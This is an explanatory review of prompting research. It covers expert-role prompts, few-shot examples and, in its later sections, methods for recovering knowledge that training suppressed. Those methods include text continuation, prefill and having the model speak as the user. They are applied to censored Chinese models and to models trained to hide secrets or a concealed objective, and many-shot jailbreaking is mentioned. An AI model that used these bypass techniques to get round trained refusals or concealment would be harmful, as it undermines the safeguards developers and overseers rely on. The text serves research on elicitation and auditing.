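Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks in 2025. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert roles did no significant harm in 78% to 100% of the tasks. A fixed role such as "expert in history" had no significant effect on average. More specific roles, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", did help, but another model had written them after reading the question, so part of the benefit may come from the hint about the topic.

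They also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. This overstates the typical effect, because it comes from the worst of several names or colours. Still, in the most sensitive models, the worst such detail made a significant difference in 59% of tasks.

The Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy". *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the report among several evaluations in which the effects on accuracy were small and hard to predict.

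Two studies disagree about whether an expert persona raises or lowers accuracy on MMLU, but neither found a large gain. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, found almost no change in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and a rise from 84.1% to 85.6% in the largest. In their view, a role helps only when the model has a good enough grasp of what such an expert knows. Longer descriptions of the expert reduced the smallest model's losses in its worst subjects, but seldom turned them into gains.

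*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on AQuA with "step by step" and 67.3% with an expert role, a gain of 44 points. But AQuA has five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing, and the model could evidently do school mathematics, since it scored about 85% on GSM8K with no role. The scoring program searched replies for a letter from A to E, so the low score may reflect the form of the replies. The study's result for Gemma 2 9B playing a poet also suggests this, because it scored 3.9% on AQuA and weak algebra can't explain a score so far below the 20% expected from blind guessing.

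Khan and colleagues tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and published only the best role and wording for each pair of model and benchmark. Even with that advantage, the role beat the better of two ordinary prompts only about two-thirds of the time.

### Models that already reason

If the early gains came mainly from making a model write out its working, they should largely disappear in reasoning models, which do so without being asked. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tests an expert role with and without a reasoning format, using a trick question about a trip to a car wash where the right answer is to drive. With no system prompt, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts. The expert role made its answers longer, but the score was still 0 of 20. Adding a format that made the model name the task before reaching a conclusion raised the score to 17 of 20. The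 role alone was not enough to produce the right answer, though this was only one question and the format was never tested without the role.

Hu and colleagues tested two models trained to reason on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Every persona raised the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the relevant field did no better than a random one. The researchers conclude that a longer prompt leads to more reasoning and that the expertise doesn't matter. Replacing the persona with neutral text of the same length would be a good test of this.

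Other recent studies provide limited evidence about reasoning models. Khan and colleagues argue that roles remain useful as a cheap substitute for such models, but none of the 20 models they tested was a reasoning model. Zhuang and colleagues took each answer directly from the probabilities of the options, so the models couldn't reason before answering. The little direct evidence available gives no reason to expect gains like those of 2023. If a model already shows its working, an expert role can't add much by prompting it to do so.

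### Where a role does help

Most people who ask a chat model to act as a doctor or an engineer want advice or a document, and multiple-choice scores reveal little about how well a model provides either. Ji and colleagues took real requests in which users had assigned a role and wrote a second version of each without the role. They ran both versions on eight models and had another model grade the answers against a checklist.

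In one example, a plain request for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries produced a generic pipeline. Adding "as a data scientist" to the request produced an answer with a method for handling rare cases and a warning that aggressive fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. The grade for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The added words contain no information about brain injuries, so the model already had this knowledge but did not show it by default.

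Across all requests, expert depth rose by 18 to 20% of the scale in four Qwen3.5 models and by about 8% in GPT-5.4, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains remained after controlling for answer length. Graders from other model families also found the gains, but disagreed about whether the answers had become more accurate.

Playing the expert also made all eight models worse at obeying exact instructions, such as a required number of sentences, by 17 to 30 points. A program checked whether they complied, so this result doesn't depend on a grader's taste. The models also gave more unsupported statistics and names, mainly because they elaborated more.

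The benefit depends on what the user wants from the answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that an expert role barely raised the average score on requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.387, and lowered it on conceptual questions from 4.435 to 4.330, where the extra terminology and hedging made the answers worse. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas improved writing and information extraction but made coding worse. A "safety monitor" persona raised one model's refusals of attempts to bypass its safety training from 53.2% to 70.9%. An "unbiased" persona can have the opposite effect and make a censored model answer more freely.

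Roles are therefore most useful for changing the depth, tone or format of an answer, or for getting a non-reasoning model to show its working. They are a poor way to improve accuracy on factual questions.

### Playing someone worse

A role can hide a model's ability more easily than it can add to it. Kong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play a "math rookie", and it scored 45.3% on AQuA, 8 points lower than with the plain question and 18.5 lower than as the maths teacher. The weights were the same each time, so a tester who saw only the rookie's score would have badly underestimated the model. But the prompt also described the rookie as always making mistakes, so the model may have been following instructions.

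Khan and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing "expert" with "amateur". All 18 scores they report fell, by 4.5% on average. But the expert prompts were the best of several, so almost any change was likely to lower the scores. Just deleting "expert" lowered them by 2.6% on average, so adding "amateur" lowered them by perhaps another 2%.

Strong models often perform too well when asked to play a weak role. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11, and told them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils averaged 68.7%. All six models scored at least 95%, and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage". So if a model scores low when prompted to play a weak role, the role isn't necessarily the cause.

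*HACHIMI-II* (2026) gets more realistic mistakes by having the model predict what a particular learner will do, instead of playing the learner. For instance, some pupils work out the average speed of a journey by averaging two speeds, which is usually wrong. To predict that mistake, the model has to know how to calculate average speed correctly and where the pupil's method differs.

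## What do a few worked examples in the prompt add?

Besides assigning the model a role, a prompt can include demonstrations that show what an answer looks like. Suppose a prompt contains the restaurant review "The soup was cold", then the label "negative", and then a new review with no label. The example shows the format (one word after the review), suggests the possible answers ("negative" and presumably "positive") and identifies the task (judging the review, not summarising it). If a second example labels "Lovely food, slow service" as negative, the model may also learn that mixed reviews count as negative here, which it could not have known otherwise.

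### GPT-3

Few-shot prompts became widely known through GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. They did not fine-tune it for any of the tasks. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | No examples | One | Many |
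|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

In LAMBADA the missing word always ends the sentence, but a base model cannot know this and may predict a word that continues the sentence instead. Examples written as sentences with a blank at the end can let the model infer that exactly one word is missing. A single example made the model's predictions worse, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the pattern.

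WebQuestions is better evidence of a hidden capability. Accuracy nearly tripled, even though the examples were other questions with their answers and could hardly have supplied the facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3. Accuracy rose much less on TriviaQA, where the model did well without examples.

Examples could also introduce something new. After one demonstration, GPT-3 used made-up words in plausible sentences when given their definitions, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument. Examples hardly helped on some other tasks. GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, however many examples it had.

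Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had learnt in training. They expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from training, for instance, but GPT-3 might learn to unscramble words from the examples alone.

### Examples with random answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples need correct labels. They ran six language models, from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 up to GPT-3, with two inference methods each. The tasks came from 26 datasets, 16 of them classification (such as detecting hate speech) and 10 multiple choice, though the two largest models were tested on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 examples, which either all had their correct labels or all had labels picked at random from the possible ones.

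Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models generally still scored higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Giving only the texts or only the labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. However, a version of GPT-2 specially trained to use demonstrations kept 95% of its gain in classification when the examples were random sentences with random labels, so the examples gave that model little more than the format and the list of labels.

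Random labels can't teach the rule, so the gains that remained with them are good evidence that the examples revealed abilities the models already had. Min and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that examples may not help with a task whose rule the model didn't learn in training.

There are exceptions to these averages. On a dataset of financial news, one model's score fell by nearly 14 points with random labels. Several models also scored close to chance on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much.

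### Larger models follow the answers

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them, so that every positive example was labelled negative and vice versa. In a task with two options, a model that ignores the reversal should keep its score, and one that follows it should fall below 50%. Small models' scores hardly changed, but text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It had evidently learnt the reversed rule from the prompt and applied it in place of what it had learnt in training.

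GPT-3's accuracy never fell clearly below chance, even at the model's largest size. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, which may be why they saw so little effect from the labels.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that a positive review was "bar" and a negative one "foo". A model can succeed only by learning from the examples which word goes with which kind of review. Large models did nearly as well as with ordinary labels, while small ones did much worse. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gives further evidence that models use the labels in the examples, from two families of open models, LLaMA and Falcon. When these models did better than chance with correct labels, they usually did significantly worse with reversed ones.

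Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a Google base model, with Flan-PaLM, the same model further trained on instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning the meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. When all the labels were reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below 50%. So a model trained on instructions may learn arbitrary labels from examples but still fail to follow examples that contradict what it learned in training.

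These experiments show that a tester has to repeat the control on each model and task, though they don't overturn the finding of Min and colleagues. Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with correctly answered examples and 67% with randomly answered ones. Then 17 of the 20 extra points don't depend on the answers being right, and at most the other 3 can come from the model learning the rule from the examples. With a large model and an unfamiliar task, most of the gain could easily depend on the answers being right.

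*LittleLearner* (2026) tests worked examples on a model that is certain to lack a skill. The researchers trained a five-billion-parameter model on material that stopped at the level of American elementary school, then gave it worked solutions to maths problems. The examples produced modest gains on problems within that level but none on harder ones, although the model's answers to those became shorter and more like the examples. At least in a model of this size, a few demonstrations did not supply the missing mathematics.

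### Three examples in place of post-training

If examples can bring out single skills, they might also bring out the general behaviour of an assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL, which puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with carefully written answers. One question is about renewable energy. Another asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and the answer is sympathetic, declines to help with torture and suggests something better.

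OpenAI's models scored the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with no examples, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while Meta's own chat version averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official chat versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. URIAL did badly on coding and mathematics.

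Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training is mostly superficial. They also had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers, and checked at each token what the base model would have predicted next. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and most of the large differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". This probably overstates the similarity, because at each step the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had already begun, and that partial answer was itself a good demonstration.

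In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test marked out of 10. The gaps were much larger for newer and stronger models. Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 in its chat version, while base GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL and the released model averaged 8.99. Much of the deficit came from the second turn, where base GPT-4 scored 5.04. URIAL's examples all have a single turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

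They also found that the examples helped less than they had appeared to. Lin and colleagues had the models choose the most likely token every time, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base Mistral 7B model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The description of the assistant, which is the part of the prompt that resembles a role, made no significant difference.

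Zhao and colleagues then took the three examples apart. These are the first-turn scores for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 4.48 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.69 |
| Questions with answers from a different kind of task | 3.73 |

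The answers alone gave most of the benefit, which fits the view that examples mainly show the model a style. But mismatched answers did real harm, unlike the random labels of Min and colleagues. With six examples instead of three, swapping the answers among the questions lowered the score from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the score with no examples. The model could still answer questions but was probably imitating an assistant whose replies had nothing to do with them, so bad examples can hide an ability just as a weak role can.

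### Choice, order and number

Min and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even the order of the examples in a few-shot prompt can affect the results. Eight examples can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and nobody tests them all, so a low score may only mean that the tester used a bad order.

The choice of examples can matter too. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example, and the best one raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. They picked it for its effect on that benchmark, so some of the gain will be luck. On a different benchmark, the same example helped Llama but made Mistral 7B slightly worse. But when Lin and colleagues replaced all three of their examples, Mistral's average score only moved from 4.63 to 4.64.

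Choosing examples that resemble the question doesn't reliably help. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), randomly chosen examples did at least as well as the most similar ones on all seven reasoning datasets. On six of the seven, random examples also scored within about two points of a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step with no examples. On the seventh, they raised accuracy from 41.8% to 76.0%.

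The useful number of examples depends on what the model has to learn from them. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight, and Zhao and colleagues little beyond 10 to 30. In *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025), however, Google's Gemini scored 0.69 (out of 1) with six examples and 0.77 with 600. A possible explanation, suggested by Min and colleagues, is that a model can learn the format and the range of answers from a handful of examples but needs many more to learn which answer goes with which input. Gemini may not have become better at recognising emotions, though. When the emotion study's researchers read cases where models disagreed with the official labels, they usually thought the models were right, so the extra examples may have taught Gemini the labellers' habits instead.

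Models also differ in how well they use examples. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on questions about images from materials science. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's score from 52.17% to 73.52% on one set of questions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were inconsistent, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, did notably worse with examples.

Brown and colleagues found that larger models gained more from examples, but among recent chat models, smaller ones can gain more. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four on text classification. GPT-5.2 mostly gained 1 to 3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained over 10%. A strong chat model already understands most plain requests, so examples clarify less. GPT-5.2's larger gains, of nearly 4%, were on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, where examples can show how the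 labellers made their judgments.

### Mathematics and the marking problem

Mathematics used to be a standard example of the benefits of few-shot prompts, with examples that showed the working as well as the answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that part of the benefit came from a scoring error. Common scoring programs for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, take the last number in a reply as the answer. Models given no examples often put the answer in a box, as the prompt instructed, and the program misread it. Examples led the models to end their replies in a format the program could read. When the researchers corrected the program, the prompt without examples did better than any of the few-shot prompts.

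With the marking fixed, worked examples didn't reliably beat the plain request in recent models such as Qwen2.5. This held for several ways of choosing the examples, and for examples written by stronger models. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest of these recent models, which suggests that it mostly didn't use them. But older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved significantly with worked solutions. Since the corrected marking removed any advantage from format, the examples must have helped these models to reason. Like the role prompts of 2023, they helped models that didn't already reason well by default.

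### Reasoning models

*A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024) reports that OpenAI advised users of o1, its first reasoning model, that examples might not help. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), o1-preview beat GPT-4 on medical questions even when GPT-4 had an elaborate prompt with selected examples. That prompting method had once cut errors on one medical exam by nearly half. The limitations section of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that few-shot prompts consistently worsen the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and stating the output format.

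Even detailed, relevant examples can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five smaller reasoning models full solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, to problems similar to the one in question. Accuracy fell in every model. On AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points.

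Wang and colleagues identify two causes. Sometimes the model treats the new problem as if it were the example and copies the example's steps. One example rightly split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18, but the model did the same in a problem about divisibility by 22, where it was wrong. In other cases, the model fails to use a method from the example that would have worked. The length of the example solutions may also have contributed, since Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that long inputs can impair reasoning.

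The examples did help, however, when Wang and colleagues had models compare the example problem with the new one, write down which ideas might carry over, and then solve the new problem without the old solution in view. On AIME, the score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 12 points. o1-mini gained only 2.7 points, which means little on such a short exam. This procedure also gives the model extra rounds of work, but it did better than other methods that use extra computation.

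Results from 2026 are mostly less dramatic. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would do better. Three examples changed its accuracy from 57.65% to 57.89% with low reasoning, from 59.61% to 59.03% with medium and from 61.10% to 60.41% with high. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point is noise, so the examples made no clear difference at any setting. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of such comparisons did better than GPT-5, so there was something to learn that three examples could not convey. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in scenarios with altered everyday rules, found that examples lowered scores for nearly all the models it tested. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and 88% to 98% with them.

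Prompts have generally moved away from examples, but Lambert makes an exception for tasks that a model has not been trained to do. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) provides a recent case. The prompt describes a small graph through a random walk between points named after fruit, and the model has to work out which fruit lies two steps to the right. GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning turned off, exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 examples. The strong models did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the walk, so they had been using the layout of the graph and not just ruling out unlikely fruit. With reasoning on, such a model might need fewer examples or none, but the experiment did not test this.

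## Can role-play and examples recover knowledge that training suppressed?

Most of the models discussed so far that failed a plain request had misread it or answered in an unhelpful style. Censored models are a harder case because their developers trained them not to give the right answer. Casademunt and colleagues compared ways of getting past this training in open Chinese models, which anyone can download and prompt in any format. Earlier researchers had mostly trained models to keep secrets and then tried to extract those secrets, but a secret implanted for an experiment may be easier to extract than one produced by a developer's own training.

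### Ninety questions on censored topics

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of twelve topics, including Tibet, Hong Kong and Liu Xiaobo, the dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Qwen3-32B, the main model in the study, answered all 960 questions five times each. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to choose their prompts and 90 for the test. They counted a falsehood as worse than a refusal, so the test is weighted towards questions that Qwen3-32B tends to answer falsely.

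Qwen3 can give very different answers to the same question. When asked about Uyghur cemeteries in Xinjiang, it once described a Human Rights Watch report that some had been replaced by infrastructure projects, but another time it wrote that such claims "lack factual basis".

To make an answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answer each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared in at least three of these answers and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 facts, some of them fairly obscure. One is that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired Charter 08, the manifesto Liu helped to write.

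Each method produced ten answers per question. Gemini gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100, based on both accuracy and completeness. It also recorded which facts each answer stated and which the answer contradicted.

### What the prompts recovered

The simplest method was to place an instruction before the conversation. The researchers tried five instructions, three of which gave the model a role: an investigative journalist, an academic researcher or a neutral encyclopedia. The instruction that worked best on Qwen3-32B assigned no role and told the model to be completely honest and never withhold facts.

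The few-shot prompt contained sixteen truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions with questions such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds.

The third method, text continuation, drops the chat format. The prompt reads like a document about a censored Chinese AI system. It contains the question, a refusal from the "Chinese AI", and a comment that the Communist Party approves of this reply and that a more objective AI would answer roughly as follows. The document stops after the label "Unbiased AI", and the model continues it.

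These are the results for Qwen3-32B. The last column counts answers that contradict at least one fact in the key.

| Method | Honesty score | Facts stated (%) | Answers with a falsehood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 |
| Honesty instruction | 52.3 | 57.2 | 35.2 |
| Sixteen examples | 66.1 | 72.3 | 20.7 |
| Text continuation | 62.9 | 53.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain question | 94.0 | 82.0 | 3.9 |

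The honesty instruction made the answers more complete but hardly reduced the falsehoods. The examples and the text continuation improved completeness and reduced falsehoods, closing a little under half of the gap to the uncensored model. That model had an advantage because the answer key was drawn from its own answers.

Text continuation removes the chat format, gives the model a new character to write for, and presents the official answer as censorship, all at once. The researchers tried two other documents without the chat format. In one, an author explains how he writes the lines of an AI assistant. The other is presented as a transcript of Anthropic's Claude. The "Chinese AI" document did best on the ten development questions, so its wording probably helps, but nobody tried the same wording inside an ordinary chat.

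The document also hints at the answer by implying that the official line is wrong, so a model that knew nothing about Uyghur cemeteries could often be right just by contradicting the Chinese government. It could not guess the link to Charter 77 this way.

Repeating the plain question also recovers many of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. By this measure, they recovered 68.8% of the facts from Qwen3-32B with the plain question, 85.9% with the examples and 85.1% with text continuation. With the plain question, however, the model contradicted 22.2% of the facts more often than it stated them, and someone who doesn't already know the truth can't tell which ones. The examples reduced that share to 8.3%.

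The model could help with the sorting. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own plain answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better, with 89.8% and 6.1%. Qwen3-32B was less reliable when asked to confess to errors in its last reply, and falsely confessed after 27% of its truthful answers. So it could usually recognise a falsehood it had just produced, which is further evidence that it had the relevant knowledge.

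The prompts were less effective on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model with a default honesty score of 17.2. The best instruction, the neutral encyclopedia role, raised the score by less than three points and doubled refusals from 17.6% to 35.4% of answers. Sixteen examples increased the share of facts it stated from 14.1% to 33.7%, but 48.4% of its answers contained a falsehood, slightly more than before.

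Fine-tuning worked much better on this model. The researchers trained it on conversations in which an assistant honestly assesses whether its previous reply was truthful. None of these conversations were about censored topics. The model then stated 52.3% of the facts, so the prompts had failed to elicit much of what it knew.

### Why did the examples work?

Random chat in the prompt also made the model more honest, so Casademunt and colleagues attribute most of the effect to filling the context with earlier conversation. They suggest that the censorship training may be less effective in a long conversation than when the model answers a single question.

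The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which is also censored, offers a clue. Casademunt and colleagues' summary of their study includes the model's response to a question about China's 2018 removal of presidential term limits. The model wrote that the user had asked about subjects from astrology to politics and seemed inquisitive and free of strong ideological bias, then planned a factual answer. Perhaps the examples work partly by making the user look curious and without an agenda, which random chat could also do.

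A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it gives an answer, though. A better test would fill the context with an equally long technical manual. If honesty rose just as much, the impression the user makes could not explain the increase.

Honesty peaked at 16 examples and had begun to fall by 32. The researchers had expected it to keep rising, as in many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a very large number of examples to make a model break its rules. The decline suggests that the effect of the examples does not come only from filling the context. But this comparison used only the ten development questions, so the best number of examples is uncertain.

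Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat instructions and replies not designed to teach honesty, also made the models more truthful. The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the replies. The researchers suggest that the original replies may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. This can't explain why the sixteen truthful examples worked, because each model had written its own.

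### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried the two best prompts on three much larger models. The table gives honesty scores.

| Model | Plain question | Sixteen examples | Text continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 50.5 | 75.6 |

Most of these gains are much bigger than those on Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest default score and the highest score with text continuation, so its default behaviour didn't indicate how much knowledge it had. The result is also surprising because DeepSeek's developers warn that few-shot prompts make this model perform worse. Their warning concerns examples of how to do a task, whereas here the model could already answer the questions and the examples only had to make it more likely to do so.

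None of the methods removed every falsehood. On DeepSeek-R1, text continuation reduced the share of answers containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%, which is too close to GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9% for the difference to mean much. The examples helped much less on Qwen3.5, reducing the share from 43.8% to 31.0%.

After answering, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often added more questions about subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, each with a censored reply and an "unbiased" one. So besides the facts, these models have learned fairly accurately which subjects China censors.

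Not all Chinese models need elicitation to answer honestly. Casademunt and colleagues report that GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high on honesty by default, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship.

### Speaking as the user

Qwen3-32B became less honest when researchers had it write as the user. After it answered a question, they had it continue a user message that began with "No," followed by the question rephrased as the start of a statement. If the developers had trained only the assistant to follow the official line, the messages the model wrote as the user might be uncensored.

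The honesty score fell from 42.8 to 37.9. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's sentence and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was almost always still censored. The smaller Qwen model tended to stop after a few words. Its falsehoods fell from 45.4% of answers to 14.9%, but it stated only 8.6% of the facts.

Prefill, which supplies the first words of the assistant's reply, worked better. If the question was how human rights groups had described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees, the reply would begin "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". Prefill raised Qwen3-32B's score to 53.4, about as much as the honesty instruction did.

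The idea of speaking as the user came from an earlier audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. When the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not.

### Models trained to keep a harmless secret

Speaking as the user was much more successful for Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to make use of a piece of information while refusing to reveal it, in three settings:

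- **A secret word.** A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- **A hidden instruction.** A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction, for example to answer in the style of a telegram, but refuses to reveal it. The instruction arrives with the user's question in Base64, a standard way of encoding text.
- **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma answers as if the user were a woman, or in a second version a man, but denies knowing. For instance, it might recommend 18 mg of iron a day to a woman and 8 mg to a man.

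The training data never stated the word or the gender, so the models had to infer them.

In each trial, a smaller model read an exchange with the secret-keeper and guessed the secret. For the word and the gender, the table gives the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, it gives a rating out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came.

| Secret | Direct demand | Prefill | Speaking as the user | Many examples |
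|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Instruction | 13.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 18.0 |
| Gender | 50.5 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 56.1 |

Random guessing would score 50 on gender. The results average the male and female versions, so a model that always completed the user's sentence with "woman" would also score 50. The score of 97.7 must therefore come from what the models had learnt.

Some of the direct demands were simple role-play. In one, the user claimed to be a developer testing the model's core functions, and in another, the user announced that the guessing game was over. Neither approach worked well, because the researchers had trained the models to resist such tricks.

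To make the model speak as the user, the researchers wrote an assistant message saying that it can't guess the user's gender but is sure the user knows it. The user's reply then begins "For your information, I am:" and the model completes it. As in the censorship study, the theory is that training taught only the assistant to withhold what the model knows. But prefill, which keeps the assistant's voice, worked almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from giving the model a sentence to finish, and changing the speaker adds little.

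For gender, the success rate depended heavily on the opening words, ranging from 44.6% to 88.0% across ten prefills in preliminary tests. A tester who tried only the worst prefill would have concluded that the model didn't know the gender. For the hidden instruction, all ten prefills scored at least 98%. Llama could already decode some Base64 before this training, so the prefill only had to get it to write out the decoded text.

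None of the prompts in the table recovered the secret word, "gold", reliably. With a prefill, the model seldom refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues think that training had strongly suppressed the English word. The success rate rose dramatically when they combined a prefill with a request for the word in another language, which let the model reveal the idea of gold without using the English word. Asking for another language without the prefill didn't work.

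The few-shot prompt in this study contained about 8,000 tokens of examples in which a user shares a secret, such as a Wi-Fi password, and the assistant immediately repeats it. It barely helped, although prompting with sixteen examples had been among the best methods on censored models. One reason may be that Gemma 2 can't handle a longer prompt. In early trials on the hidden instruction, examples of an assistant decoding other Base64 instructions worked better, but a real auditor wouldn't know to write those.

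It's also possible that examples can weaken a general habit of caution but not the effect of direct training against revealing one particular thing. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in their models, secrets and examples.

Speaking as the user probably worked for gender because people know their own gender and can state it in one word. It failed for censored history because a question about Xinjiang needs a paragraph of facts, which users seldom write, so the model either stops early or returns to the assistant's voice. The secrets may also have been easier to extract because Cywiński and colleagues implanted each one in a single round of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that secrets from a longer and more complex training process could be harder to find. Neither study tested models that deliberately do badly on a test.

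### Knowledge that training was meant to erase

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, for example because it comes from copyrighted books or could help someone do harm, whereas censorship training only has to stop the model from stating it. If a prompt can recover the knowledge without supplying it, then the unlearning only suppressed it.

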